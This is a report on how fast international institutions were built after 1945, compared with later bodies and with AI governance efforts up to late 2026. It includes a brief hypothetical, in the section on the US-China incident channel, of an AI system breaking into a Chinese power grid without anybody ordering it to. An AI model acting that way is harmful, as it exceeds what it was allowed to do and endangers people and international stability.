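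Delegates at Bretton Woods had also postponed difficult questions, but the United States settled those almost alone at the Savannah conference. By contrast, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could hold up the agreements on supplying troops to the United Nations.

This explanation fits the ITO less well. It had the same American sponsors as the Fund and could have started without the Soviet Union. Congress could have approved it by simple majorities, as it did the Fund. But the Fund's supporters made their case while the country was still at war, and Truman sent the ITO's charter to Congress almost four years after the fighting ended.

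## Why institution-building went so fast

The need for Soviet or congressional consent explains where several schemes stopped, but not why governments could complete the United Nations in 743 days when their successors spent 21 years on the law of the sea. Historians and political scientists have proposed at least eight causes. Most of these scholars were explaining the form of the institutions or why they lasted, so readers usually have to work out how each cause would have saved time.

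### What a dominant winner can offer

The best-known account of American preponderance, the country's large lead over all others in wealth and military power, is *After Victory*, by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000). He treats victory in a great war as a windfall of power. The winner can use that power to dominate, it can withdraw, or it can exchange some of the power for lasting rules that other states will accept. To get those rules, it must convince weaker states, by accepting limits on itself, that it will neither bully nor desert them. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which losing an election does not mean losing everything.

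A bargain like this would shorten negotiations because everyone starts from the dominant state's draft. Weaker governments also have a reason to sign early, since without rules they would have no protection from that state's power. But according to Ikenberry, a government that expects the leading state to decline might gain by waiting for a better offer. Britain could not wait in 1945 because it needed dollars within months.

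The United States accepted some limits, including the scarce-currency clause, but it also capped its financial liability and kept a veto in the Security Council, so it is debatable how tightly these institutions bound it. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* calls Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubts its central idea of "binding institutions". Ikenberry also expects democracies to make such commitments more easily than other states, so the veto, rather than his theory, would have to explain why Stalin accepted the UN Charter.

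*Pushing Restraint* (Roberts, 2001), a historian's review of the book, calls for more history. The history of the late 1940s is hard to square with a theory based on power. In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, yet the plan for atomic control deadlocked. In 1948 no other country came close to American economic strength, yet the trade organisation failed too. American dominance may have been needed for some of the successes, but it cannot have been enough on its own.

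Ikenberry had already made a similar point about money in his 1992 article *A world economy restored*, where he called explanations based on power and interests helpful but incomplete. A year later, he expanded the argument, writing that American power can explain why the post-war economy was open, but that several designs would have suited the United States and the talks could also have ended in stalemate.

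### Why money moved faster than trade

*The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (Ikenberry, 1993) attributes the Bretton Woods agreement to a loose community of British and American economists. The two governments had started with trade in the summer of 1941, when the State Department wanted Britain to give up imperial preference, the lower tariffs within its empire, in return for lend-lease aid. Keynes told Acheson that the draft clause imposed "an ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century". The trade talks stalled, and the two treasuries turned to monetary issues instead.

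The officials there already shared most of their aims. They wanted stable, freely exchangeable currencies, with international agreement on changes in rates. They also wanted a common reserve, so that a country in deficit would not have to cut jobs and spending immediately, and enough international management to let each government pursue full employment. They could therefore spend their time on limits and conditions.

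The plan could also win support more easily than either pure free trade or closed blocs. Free traders expected it to expand commerce, while economic planners saw it as Keynesian management on a world scale. Ikenberry thinks nothing similar was available in 1919, because economists still disagreed widely about money and governments had not yet accepted responsibility for employment.

The same two governments negotiated over money and trade in the same years, but the comparison is not quite a controlled experiment, because organised opposition was stronger in trade. L. S. Pressnell, a monetary historian whose comment appears with the chapter, points out that British and American experts reached agreement on trade as well, in the "Washington principles" of autumn 1943. Politicians in both countries then retreated under pressure from farmers and other groups.

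Keynes thought his monetary plan benefited from being "so damn boring". John Odell, another commentator on the chapter, doubts this because American bankers fought the Fund vigorously, and later monetary plans failed although they were surely just as dull. In the late 1960s, for example, a community of experts formed in support of limited exchange-rate flexibility but failed to get it adopted. Odell suspects that too few of them worked inside governments.

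Leaving the work to a few experts also had a drawback. Britain took only one lawyer to Bretton Woods. He found the financial material very hard to understand, and was later unsure what the Fund's article on convertibility meant, though he had helped to draft it. The same article alarmed Keynes so much that he advised his government to reject the Fund. He stopped doing so only in mid-1945, after American officials had clarified the article.

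The UN Charter had no comparable body of experts behind it. Its drafters came from four governments with quite different plans, and they used the League as a common outline. Expert agreement can shorten a negotiation, but the Charter shows that governments can finish quickly without much of it.

### Broken rules and a closing window

Several writers describe 1945 as a critical juncture, a short period when leaders have more options than usual and their choices have longer-lasting results. Ikenberry's 1993 chapter calls such moments "breakpoints". Leaders lose faith in their old policies, small repairs cannot restore the broken rules, and politicians have to look for new coalitions. A government that refuses a new agreement can normally keep the old arrangement, but little of the old arrangement remained in 1945, so delay was less attractive.

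Kirshner and Katzenstein, in *The Downfall of the American Order?*, write that the founders had the collapse of the previous order in mind. Odell argues that the plan for the International Monetary Fund had few respectable rivals because the gold standard and floating exchange rates had both failed within the negotiators' memory. He thinks the best time to promote almost any reform is soon after an experience that people can see as proof against the alternatives.

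The destruction of the old order does not by itself explain why institution-building went so fast after the Second World War. The First World War had also destroyed it, but the economist Alvin Hansen wrote in 1945 that governments afterwards had mainly wanted to restore the automatic workings of the pre-war economy.

Historians cannot use a critical juncture to explain why governments built so much in a period if they call it a critical juncture because governments built so much. The end of a great war is a better marker, since anyone can date it without knowing what followed. *After Victory* lists the great settlements as those of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds that leading states turned to institutions only from 1815. At least two great wars, those settled in 1648 and 1713, therefore ended without producing anything like the UN. The Marshall Plan also came two years after the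 fighting stopped, so the war cannot directly explain its timing.

The idea of a policy window, a limited period in which politicians can adopt what was previously impossible, is easier to check, because support should fall as the window closes. The House approved Bretton Woods by a huge majority in June 1945, while the United States was still at war with Japan. Eleven months later, the Senate split evenly on whether to end its debate on the British loan. In 1950 neither house voted on the trade organisation. These measures differed in cost and content, so the sequence suggests but does not show that a window was closing. Support also did not simply decline, since the Marshall Plan passed by large majorities in 1948. This suggests that a new emergency can open another window.

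### Plans made early by a few people

White warned in his April 1942 draft that it might be "positively dangerous" to reach the end of the war unprepared. Preparing early gets much of the work done before the opportunity arises, though it does not reduce the total. Of the 935 days of drafting for the Fund and the Bank, 914 came before the Bretton Woods conference. For the UN, 483 of 545 days came before the San Francisco conference.

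Odell notes that political agendas can shift suddenly, which favours whoever has a sound proposal ready. Keynes had set out his ideas on international money fairly clearly by April 1933, when governments were not ready to adopt them.

Engelsberg Ideas' *World order* argues that the post-war settlement was built like a cathedral, through improvisation and reversals rather than from a blueprint. This fits the Marshall Plan, which nobody had drafted when Marshall spoke, and the provisional tariff agreement that outlasted the trade organisation. It fits the Charter poorly, because the plan for the Security Council came through San Francisco almost unchanged. Preparation clearly helped, but the Marshall Plan, which took 315 days, shows that governments can sometimes manage without it.

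The case for a small drafting group is partly arithmetic. Among n governments there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose demands might conflict:

- 2 governments: 1 pair.
- 4 governments: 6 pairs.
- 44 governments: 946 pairs.

Counting pairs of negotiators overstates the burden, because they do not really bargain pair by pair, but the burden still grows as more parties join. Mikesell recalled that there was no time to debate more than two plans for the Fund, although Canada and France had written their own.

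Odell suggests getting one or two dominant powers to agree before bringing in the others. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England reached such an agreement in 1987, before the Group of Ten, a club of leading industrial countries, reached an accord on how much capital banks must hold. He adds that the 1985 Plaza agreement on exchange rates succeeded after starting with a wider group.

Limiting the number of negotiators does not resolve conflicts between them. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had twelve members and the Military Staff Committee only five, but neither could settle the dispute between the Soviet Union and the United States.

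### Agreeing before the allies stopped needing one another

During the war, a government that walked out of a conference risked the alliance as well as the agreement under negotiation. Stalin accepted the UN's voting formula in February 1945, three months before Germany surrendered. Soviet delegates signed the Final Act at Bretton Woods in 1944, but their government did not join the International Monetary Fund by the deadline in December 1945, after the war had ended. Negotiations on atomic control and on troops for the Security Council began only after victory, and Soviet and American officials deadlocked in both.

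The timing fits, but the atomic plan also required much more of the Soviet Union than the Charter did, and Stalin would probably have refused it in 1944 too.

Mikesell thought war was a poor time for long-range planning, because leaders and the public were busy with winning. But he also thought that people in the middle of a war see more clearly why they must avoid the mistakes that led to it. Ministers' preoccupation with the war may even have helped, by leaving officials like White and Keynes unusually free to make a deal.

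Even during the war, domestic approval was not assured. According to Odell's comment, the chairman of the House banking committee told Morgenthau in March 1945, with fighting still going on in Europe, that most of the committee's members opposed the Bretton Woods bill.

Roosevelt and Morgenthau had the Senate's rejection of the League in mind when they put members of Congress from both parties on the delegation, which Woodrow Wilson had failed to do in 1919. The Treasury hired a publicity specialist and helped journalists write articles, including one called "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million shops. By mid-May most of the letters reaching Congress supported the bill, and the House passed it three weeks later. The campaign was not the only cause, since the compromise on supervising the Fund also won votes, but the war alone does not explain why a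 committee majority changed its position in three months.

Officials still remembered 1919 when they finished the Havana Charter for the trade organisation, but they waited 400 days to send it to Congress because other measures came first. Their knowledge of how to win a vote saved time only when the administration made that vote a priority.

### What rivalry with Moscow could speed up

The Soviet threat came too late to explain the first half of the period, though it is a popular explanation for all of it. The Fund, the Bank and the UN all existed in law by the end of 1945. *After Victory* argues that the logic of the Western institutions predated the Cold War and was at least partly independent of it.

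From 1947, rivalry with the Soviet Union sped up institution-building in Western Europe because it gave Congress a reason to pay for the Marshall Plan. But it slowed work on atomic control and the agreements on troops, which had to include the Soviet Union.

### The same clock on six other institutions

Comparing 1945 with other years helps to separate causes that were all present at once that year. The table below gives the same intervals in days, and its total is the sum of drafting, ratification and start-up.

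The count for the League of Nations begins on 20 March 1918, when a British government committee submitted a draft. For the other five it begins with a public launch:

- International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, 8 December 1953.
- International Energy Agency (IEA): Henry Kissinger's proposal for joint action on oil, 12 December 1973.
- Law of the Sea Convention: opening of the UN conference that wrote it, 3 December 1973.
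- World Trade Organization (WTO): launch of trade talks in Uruguay, 20 September 1986.
- Financial Stability Board (FSB): a call by leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to enlarge an existing forum of financial regulators, 15 November 2008.

A launch usually comes before a draft, so these five drafting figures are somewhat too long beside those for the Fund and the UN.

| Institution | Drafting | Conference | Ratification | Start-up | Total | Consent needed to begin | What it could compel |
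|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 545 | 62 | 120 | 78 | 743 | Five permanent members and 24 others | Sanctions or force, subject to a veto |
| Fund | 935 | 21 | 523 | 497 | 1,955 | Holders of 65% of quotas | Exchange-rate and currency rules |
| League | 465 | 161 | 196 | 6 | 667 | Germany and three main Allied powers | Trade sanctions, on paper |
| IAEA | 1,053 | 36 | 276 | 64 | 1,393 | 18 states, including three of five named powers | Inspection of projects it assisted |
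| IEA | 341 | No single one | 0 (provisional) | 0 | 341 | Its 16 signatories | Oil stocks, and sharing in an emergency |
| Law of the Sea | 3,294 | 3,294 | 4,359 | 0 | 7,653 | 60 states | Binding settlement of many disputes |
| WTO | 2,764 | 3 | 261 | 0 | 3,025 | No fixed number; over 120 took part | Rulings backed by trade retaliation |
| FSB | 138 | Under 1 | None | 85 | 223 | G20 leaders | Nothing by law |

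The League of Nations took 76 days less to create than the UN. It had many of the same advantages, since the old order had been destroyed, the victorious powers were in charge, and British and American drafts already existed. A commission under Wilson wrote the first full text of its Covenant in eleven days in February 1919. However, the drafters had not secured the US Senate's support, and the ratification rule let the League start without the United States, so its speed did little good.

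The IAEA is an unusually close comparison to Baruch's plan for atomic energy. It dealt with the same technology during the same rivalry and also needed wide agreement, but there was no recent war to speed up negotiations. The United States began with seven friendly governments and widened the group in 1956 to twelve, including the Soviet Union. The agency they designed would inspect projects that it helped or that governments submitted to it, but it would not own mines or take away anyone's bombs. Governments agreed to this in under three years, after failing for much longer to agree on Baruch's plan. The new agency demanded less of them, but circumstances had also changed, since Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union now had its own atomic weapons.

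The two bodies in the table that were created fastest were responses to economic emergencies, one after Arab producers cut oil exports in October 1973 and the other as banks were failing in the autumn of 2008. A former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), writing in IPS Journal, says that governments in a crisis focus on what a new body must do rather than on finding the perfect institutional fit. The article's examples include the IEA and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering.

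Legal shortcuts also mattered. The IEA worked inside the OECD, and its members applied their agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, though it took full legal effect only 427 days later. The FSB took over the staff and habits of the older forum and needed no treaty. It could issue standards and embarrass members that ignored them. The IEA could do much more, since its members had to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. Sixteen importing countries with the same problem were able to accept these strong obligations quickly, and they went ahead without France, which stayed out at first.

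The Law of the Sea Convention had almost none of these advantages. About 160 governments tried to settle fishing, navigation and seabed mining as one package, by consensus. The United States rejected the mining rules in 1982, so American power did not help the treaty, and other industrial countries held back too. Governments renegotiated those rules in 1994, shortly before the treaty took effect.

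The WTO fits theories of sudden opportunity less well. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) counts the end of the Cold War with 1815, 1919 and 1945 among the moments when a new order replaced an old one. The trade talks were under way when the Berlin Wall fell, and the United States soon had no rival of comparable strength. Yet the talks broke down over farm subsidies in December 1990, and ministers did not sign the agreement creating the WTO until April 1994. The collapse of communism had discredited central planning but had not weakened the farm lobbies of Europe or America.

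### Treaties that never took effect

One objection to these explanations is that they come from successful institutions, whose causes look obvious afterwards. This partly applies to *After Victory*. In a review, Roland (2003) notes that the book relies on three familiar case studies. All three follow great wars, which suits the question of how settlements differ, but they cannot show how often governments succeed or fail at similar projects in ordinary times.

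Including the failures of the 1940s solves part of the problem. Odell goes further by listing monetary reforms that experts proposed after 1944. Governments adopted some, such as the European Monetary System, and ignored others, such as a scheme to replace the dollar as a reserve currency. Expert support looks much less powerful in this sample than it does from Bretton Woods alone.

*Tracking organizations in the world*, by Pevehouse, Nordstrom, McManus and colleagues, describes a dataset of intergovernmental organisations and their members from 1816 to 2014. The dataset can show when organisations existed, but a body that never opened, such as the trade organisation of 1948, had no members to record. Counts of new organisations therefore cannot show what share of attempts to create one failed.

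Treaty records come closer. The Union of International Associations, which catalogues international organisations, reports that 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN's secretary-general had entered into force by June 1968. The other 41, or 23 per cent, had not, though some were probably recent and took effect later.

In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) calculated how long each European country took, on average, between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force for that country. Across 61 environmental treaties from 1972 onwards, the average was 4.2 years. An earlier study by a colleague, covering 33 environmental agreements over seven decades, found an average of 5.8 years.

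By the same measure, the UN Charter took effect for its signatories between 120 and 184 days after the San Francisco signing, so even the slowest signatory was about eight times as fast as Korula's average. The gap between the Charter and ordinary treaties is probably wider than this, because both studies counted only treaties already in force. Korula, for example, left out the Law of the Sea Convention, which was nearly ten years old and still not in force.

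Her results also modestly support the idea that alarm makes countries act faster. Countries took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties on the atmosphere, including those on the ozone layer, compared with 5.2 years for treaties on river and marine pollution. Acceptance was quicker where more people worried about climate change (a correlation of −0.49 with the time taken), but slower where more people worried about their own drinking water (0.77). The opinion data covered only fourteen countries and the European Community, and she could only guess at the reasons.

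Wealth also affects how quickly countries ratify treaties. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that developed countries took an average of 359 days to ratify a WTO agreement on customs procedures, while developing and least developed countries took 832. If a treaty needs a fixed number of ratifications to take effect, it may therefore be delayed by the states with the fewest officials to spare. The Fund's rule avoided this by weighting countries by quota.

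Peacetime ratification can still be fast. The Paris Agreement on climate change entered into force in November 2016, 328 days after governments adopted it. The agreement let each country choose its own emissions target, and negotiating it had taken four years.

### The conditions, in order of importance

The ranking of the eight causes below is a judgement. Each cause can be present or absent, which gives 256 possible combinations, and there are only about a dozen cases, many of them involving the same governments, so no statistical method could separate the causes. A condition "looks necessary" if it was present for all five bodies that went from first draft or launch to operation in about two years: the League, the UN, the Marshall Plan, the IEA and the FSB.

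1. Every government or legislature that could block the scheme preferred agreement to delay. This looks necessary, and its absence explains most of the failures. It is also the condition most open to hindsight, because preferences are hardest to know before the vote.
2. A recent breakdown had made the existing arrangement hard to defend. This looks necessary for speed, though not for eventual success, since the IAEA and the WTO did without it. The breakdown need not be a war.
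3. A small group settled most of the text. This looks necessary too, but the evidence is weaker, because small groups also tend to form where governments already agree.
4. The obligations were limited, or governments had a veto, an exception or a legal short cut. This is very helpful. The IEA shows that a few governments with a common problem will accept more.
5. Officials prepared the legislature early. This is helpful in general, and close to necessary where the scheme needs a vote in Congress. The evidence is almost entirely American.
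6. One state had a large lead and accepted some limits on its power. This is helpful, but the United States had the same lead when atomic control and the trade organisation failed.
7. The governments depended on one another for something urgent, as the wartime allies did. This is helpful, on the strength of very few cases.
8. A draft was ready before the opportunity came. This is helpful, particularly for complicated texts, but the Marshall Plan managed without one.
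9. Experts in the main governments shared a diagnosis. This is helpful where organised interests are weak, and the agreement on trade in 1943 shows how little it can achieve where they are strong.
10. The members had a common rival. This is helpful only if the organisation can work without that rival.

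## How quickly international AI institutions have been created so far

Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in June 2020, but governments took up the subject much more widely in 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced much of the public to the technology. Since then they have reached several agreements, each in under a year. They have moved faster than the founders of the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund did, but have asked much less of one another.

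Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's advanced AI, so it matters whether both governments belong to an institution and what it can require of them. This section generally measures time from a public launch, as was done for the IAEA and the other later institutions, because governments rarely publish their first drafts.

### Summits and testing institutes

Britain announced the first world summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023 and opened it at Bletchley Park on 1 November, 147 days later. That day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A single host could organise this so quickly largely because the declaration contained no obligations.

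More summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The most specific promises came from companies. At Seoul, sixteen developers, one of them Chinese, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Each company would choose its own limits, and no government gained the power to check them. In Paris, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

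Seoul also produced a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Nine countries and the EU joined, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, 183 days after its members announced it. The members share testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network itself cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, dropping the word "safety".

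### The European convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose to make a treaty, which was slower. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other governments, including the United States. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and the Council's ministers adopted the treaty about 770 days later, on 17 May 2024. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September.

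The news summary *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and others signed a legally binding treaty. However, the treaty binds only those that ratify it, so signing has not yet given the United States any duties under it.

The duties would also leave out much of what worries people about advanced AI. Under the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governments must make their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government may either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or choose other measures for them. The convention excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to their national security work. It also generally doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with people's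 rights. The convention would therefore usually not restrict a company training a more powerful model in its own data centre.

The strongest clause requires each government to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on particular uses of AI, but leaves the decision to that government.

The convention needs only five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after it has them. Yet it was not in force at the end of 2025, 482 days after it opened for signature. The UN Charter had a much higher threshold but entered into force 120 days after it was signed, so a low threshold evidently does little to speed up the process when no government is in a hurry.

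China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if invited with the consent of every existing party.

### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

On 22 September 2024, as part of a wider agreement on digital technology, UN members promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular global discussion of AI governance. The General Assembly created both by resolution 338 days later, on 26 August 2025. No legislature had to ratify the resolution, because the Assembly already had the power under the Charter to create them. It had created its Atomic Energy Commission in the same way in January 1946.

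In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individual experts. They summarise research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI but do not tell governments what to do. Governments discuss the panel's findings and their own policies at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

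Every UN member may take part, so both leading powers are included. But the United States voted against the panel's members, which is a poor sign for any plan to give the panel more authority. Even the panel's firmest conclusions would not oblige governments or companies to act.

### The Shanghai organisation

China's proposal went further legally than the UN's panel, because it would create a separate organisation with its own treaty. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body of former Soviet states, dates the initiative to 26 July 2025. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), before the signing in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join. Twenty-nine governments signed that day, 355 days after the proposal.

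RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency report, lists all of them. They include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia, but not the United States, India, Japan, Britain or any member of the EU.

Later reports give the World AI Cooperation Organization 38 founding members because more governments signed after the earlier count. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, bringing the total to 37. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a total of 38 on 9 November, so one more government must have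 signed by then. Georgia had also signed the European convention in 2024, so governments can sign both.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) treats signing as enough to make a country a "founding member", which is generous at this stage. Most of the 38 countries had signed but had not yet been shown to have ratified. So far, their position is comparable to that of the Soviet Union, which signed the Final Act at Bretton Woods but did not ratify the agreements.

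### Is the agreement in force?

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, 113 days after the signing. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the committee's other votes at the same closing meeting, including those on a law on Antarctica, a revised water law and changes to fifteen other laws. Three days later, Guo still described the organisation as one that China was working to bring into operation.

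Russia needed only a government decree to accept the treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed the decree, and that the foreign ministry would have to notify China, which as depositary keeps the treaty and collects the acceptances.

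Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the day that both the agreement and the decree by which Russia accepted it take effect. The date is more plausible for the decree, because many Russian decrees take effect once seven days have passed since publication, and the 26th is eight days after Vesti.ru found this one on the official portal. If only China and Russia had accepted the agreement by then, it could have taken effect only if two acceptances were enough, which would be a remarkably low threshold for a treaty with 38 signatories. But Klerk.ru attributes its date to the text that the Russian foreign ministry published, so it may be right.

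The agreement has therefore been signed and at least two governments have accepted it, but its entry into force is unconfirmed. If it did take effect on 26 November, ratification took 133 days, close to the UN Charter's 120. The executives in Beijing and Moscow had little reason to fear a refusal at home, while the officials who took the Charter to the US Senate could be less confident of approval.

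### What the organisation can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the agreement provides for only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. It therefore does not set up a separate inspectorate or court.

The RCC notice lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds joint research and education projects, help with national strategies and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Guo said that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries. These services explain why a government with no advanced AI of its own would want to join, but none of them restricts what developers can do.

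Magliveras suggests that the organisation could grow into a regulator. Its Council might adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and the UN might then draw on them in the Global Dialogue. If governments asked the UN's scientific panel to draft a legal instrument, Magliveras thinks the panel could hardly ignore the organisation's work. Nobody has yet taken the steps this would require. The panel's current job is to assess evidence, so the General Assembly would have to give it a new mandate. The organisation's rules would still not bind the United States.

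European observers are divided over how seriously to take the new body. One contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of views from the Central European think tank CEIAS, calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, and regards Serbia's signature as a warning that European states may lend legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based rules. Another suspects that viewing the organisation mainly as a norm-setting body is the wrong starting point. Its published functions partly support this second view, since countries that receive training, software and equipment through the organisation could come to depend on Chinese technology even if its Council never writes any rules.

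China's role resembles the American role in 1944 and 1945. China made the proposal, provides the headquarters, keeps the treaty and was the first to ratify it. But the United States brought its main rival, the Soviet Union, into the UN by offering it a veto, while China has so far started without its main rival, the United States. Leaving out the United States made the negotiations much easier, but its companies are the ones that any attempt to control advanced AI would most need to reach.

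### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

After a summer of serious AI incidents, governments made several moves within a week, including a statement on 21 September in which a Finnish-led group of 20 countries and the EU asked states to explore a new international institution. This report measures the time taken to create an institution from the start of drafting, which this one has not yet reached. The Moscow Declaration of 1943 was a comparable statement of intent, but it came from the great powers.

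The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, and the heads of two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the speakers. Unlike every body described so far, the Council can make decisions that bind all UN members. In principle, it could immediately order governments to restrict their developers, but either the United States or China could veto such an order.

The United States and China dealt directly with each other at a summit that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the list of results that the White House published late on 25 September. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Donald Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. Treasury Secretary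 Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before.

Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Such a link can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI system built by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid without anybody ordering it to. An early message might persuade Beijing that Washington was not responsible. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If the American government first learned of the break-in from the company, the published terms would set no deadline for telling Beijing.

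American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed a broader version in Shenzhen in November 2026, around the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) listed 19 November as the scheduled date of the leaders' meeting. Bessent later told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

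An understanding known from one participant's interview is weak evidence of a commitment. Its meaning is also uncertain, because a person can be involved in a decision while doing very little. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of forty targets is involved, though the software has made most of the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, supported the principle but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions must stay with humans. Liao also thought there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

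At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology needed careful watching.

### Speed and power

The table gives the four intervals in days, as far as the dates allow. The ratification figure for the European convention runs only to the end of 2025.

| Body | Drafting | Conference | Ratification | Start-up | What it may do | United States | China |
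|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | 147 | Under 1 | None needed | None needed | Issue declarations | Took part | Took part |
| Network of institutes | Not public | Under 1 | None needed | 183 | Share methods, run joint tests | Member | Not a member |
| European convention | About 770 | No single one | Over 482 | Follows ratification | Bind its parties on human rights, with large exceptions | Signed | Outside |
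| UN panel and dialogue | 338 | No single one | None needed | About 170, to the panel's appointment | Assess evidence, hold discussions | UN member, voted against the panel's experts | UN member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 355 | Under 1 | 133 or more | Not begun by 9 November 2026 | Work on standards, training and joint projects | Outside | Founder |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Not public | No single one | None needed | Next meeting due by November 2026 | Talk, report incidents | Takes part | Takes part |

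Two of these drafting times, 338 and 355 days, are well below the UN's 545 days in the 1940s, so governments can still agree on a new body within a year in peacetime, without a recent war and without the United States leading. But only the European convention contains detailed duties, and it took the longest to draft. No body in the table has placed a binding obligation on both the United States and China, and none can order a developer to stop training a model or withhold it from the public.

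The EU's AI Act, which is not in this table, lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. It applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but gives the Commission no power over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. The Act took 1,198 days from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, even though the EU already had a parliament, a court and a large market that developers wanted to enter.

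## Whether a comparable window could open for governing advanced AI

Governments have created several AI bodies in under a year, but none that binds both the United States and China. Some of the conditions that let the founders of the 1940s institutions go further also hold for advanced AI, but the most important one does not, because the United States and China could each block a binding agreement and neither has yet shown that it would rather reach one than delay.

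### American strength without an American offer

The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU about 5 per cent, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. By this measure, the United States is at least as dominant as it was in 1944, when it held almost 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold.

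American dominance sped up the talks of the 1940s because the United States was willing to use it in bargaining. Britain accepted American rules partly because it needed dollars within months. Advanced chips could serve the same purpose today, but in November 2026 Washington was withholding them to stay ahead. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

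Estimates of that lead vary. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. Either belief discourages a bargain, because a Chinese government that expects to catch up soon can wait for better terms, and an American government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to offer terms.

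### What each government is afraid of

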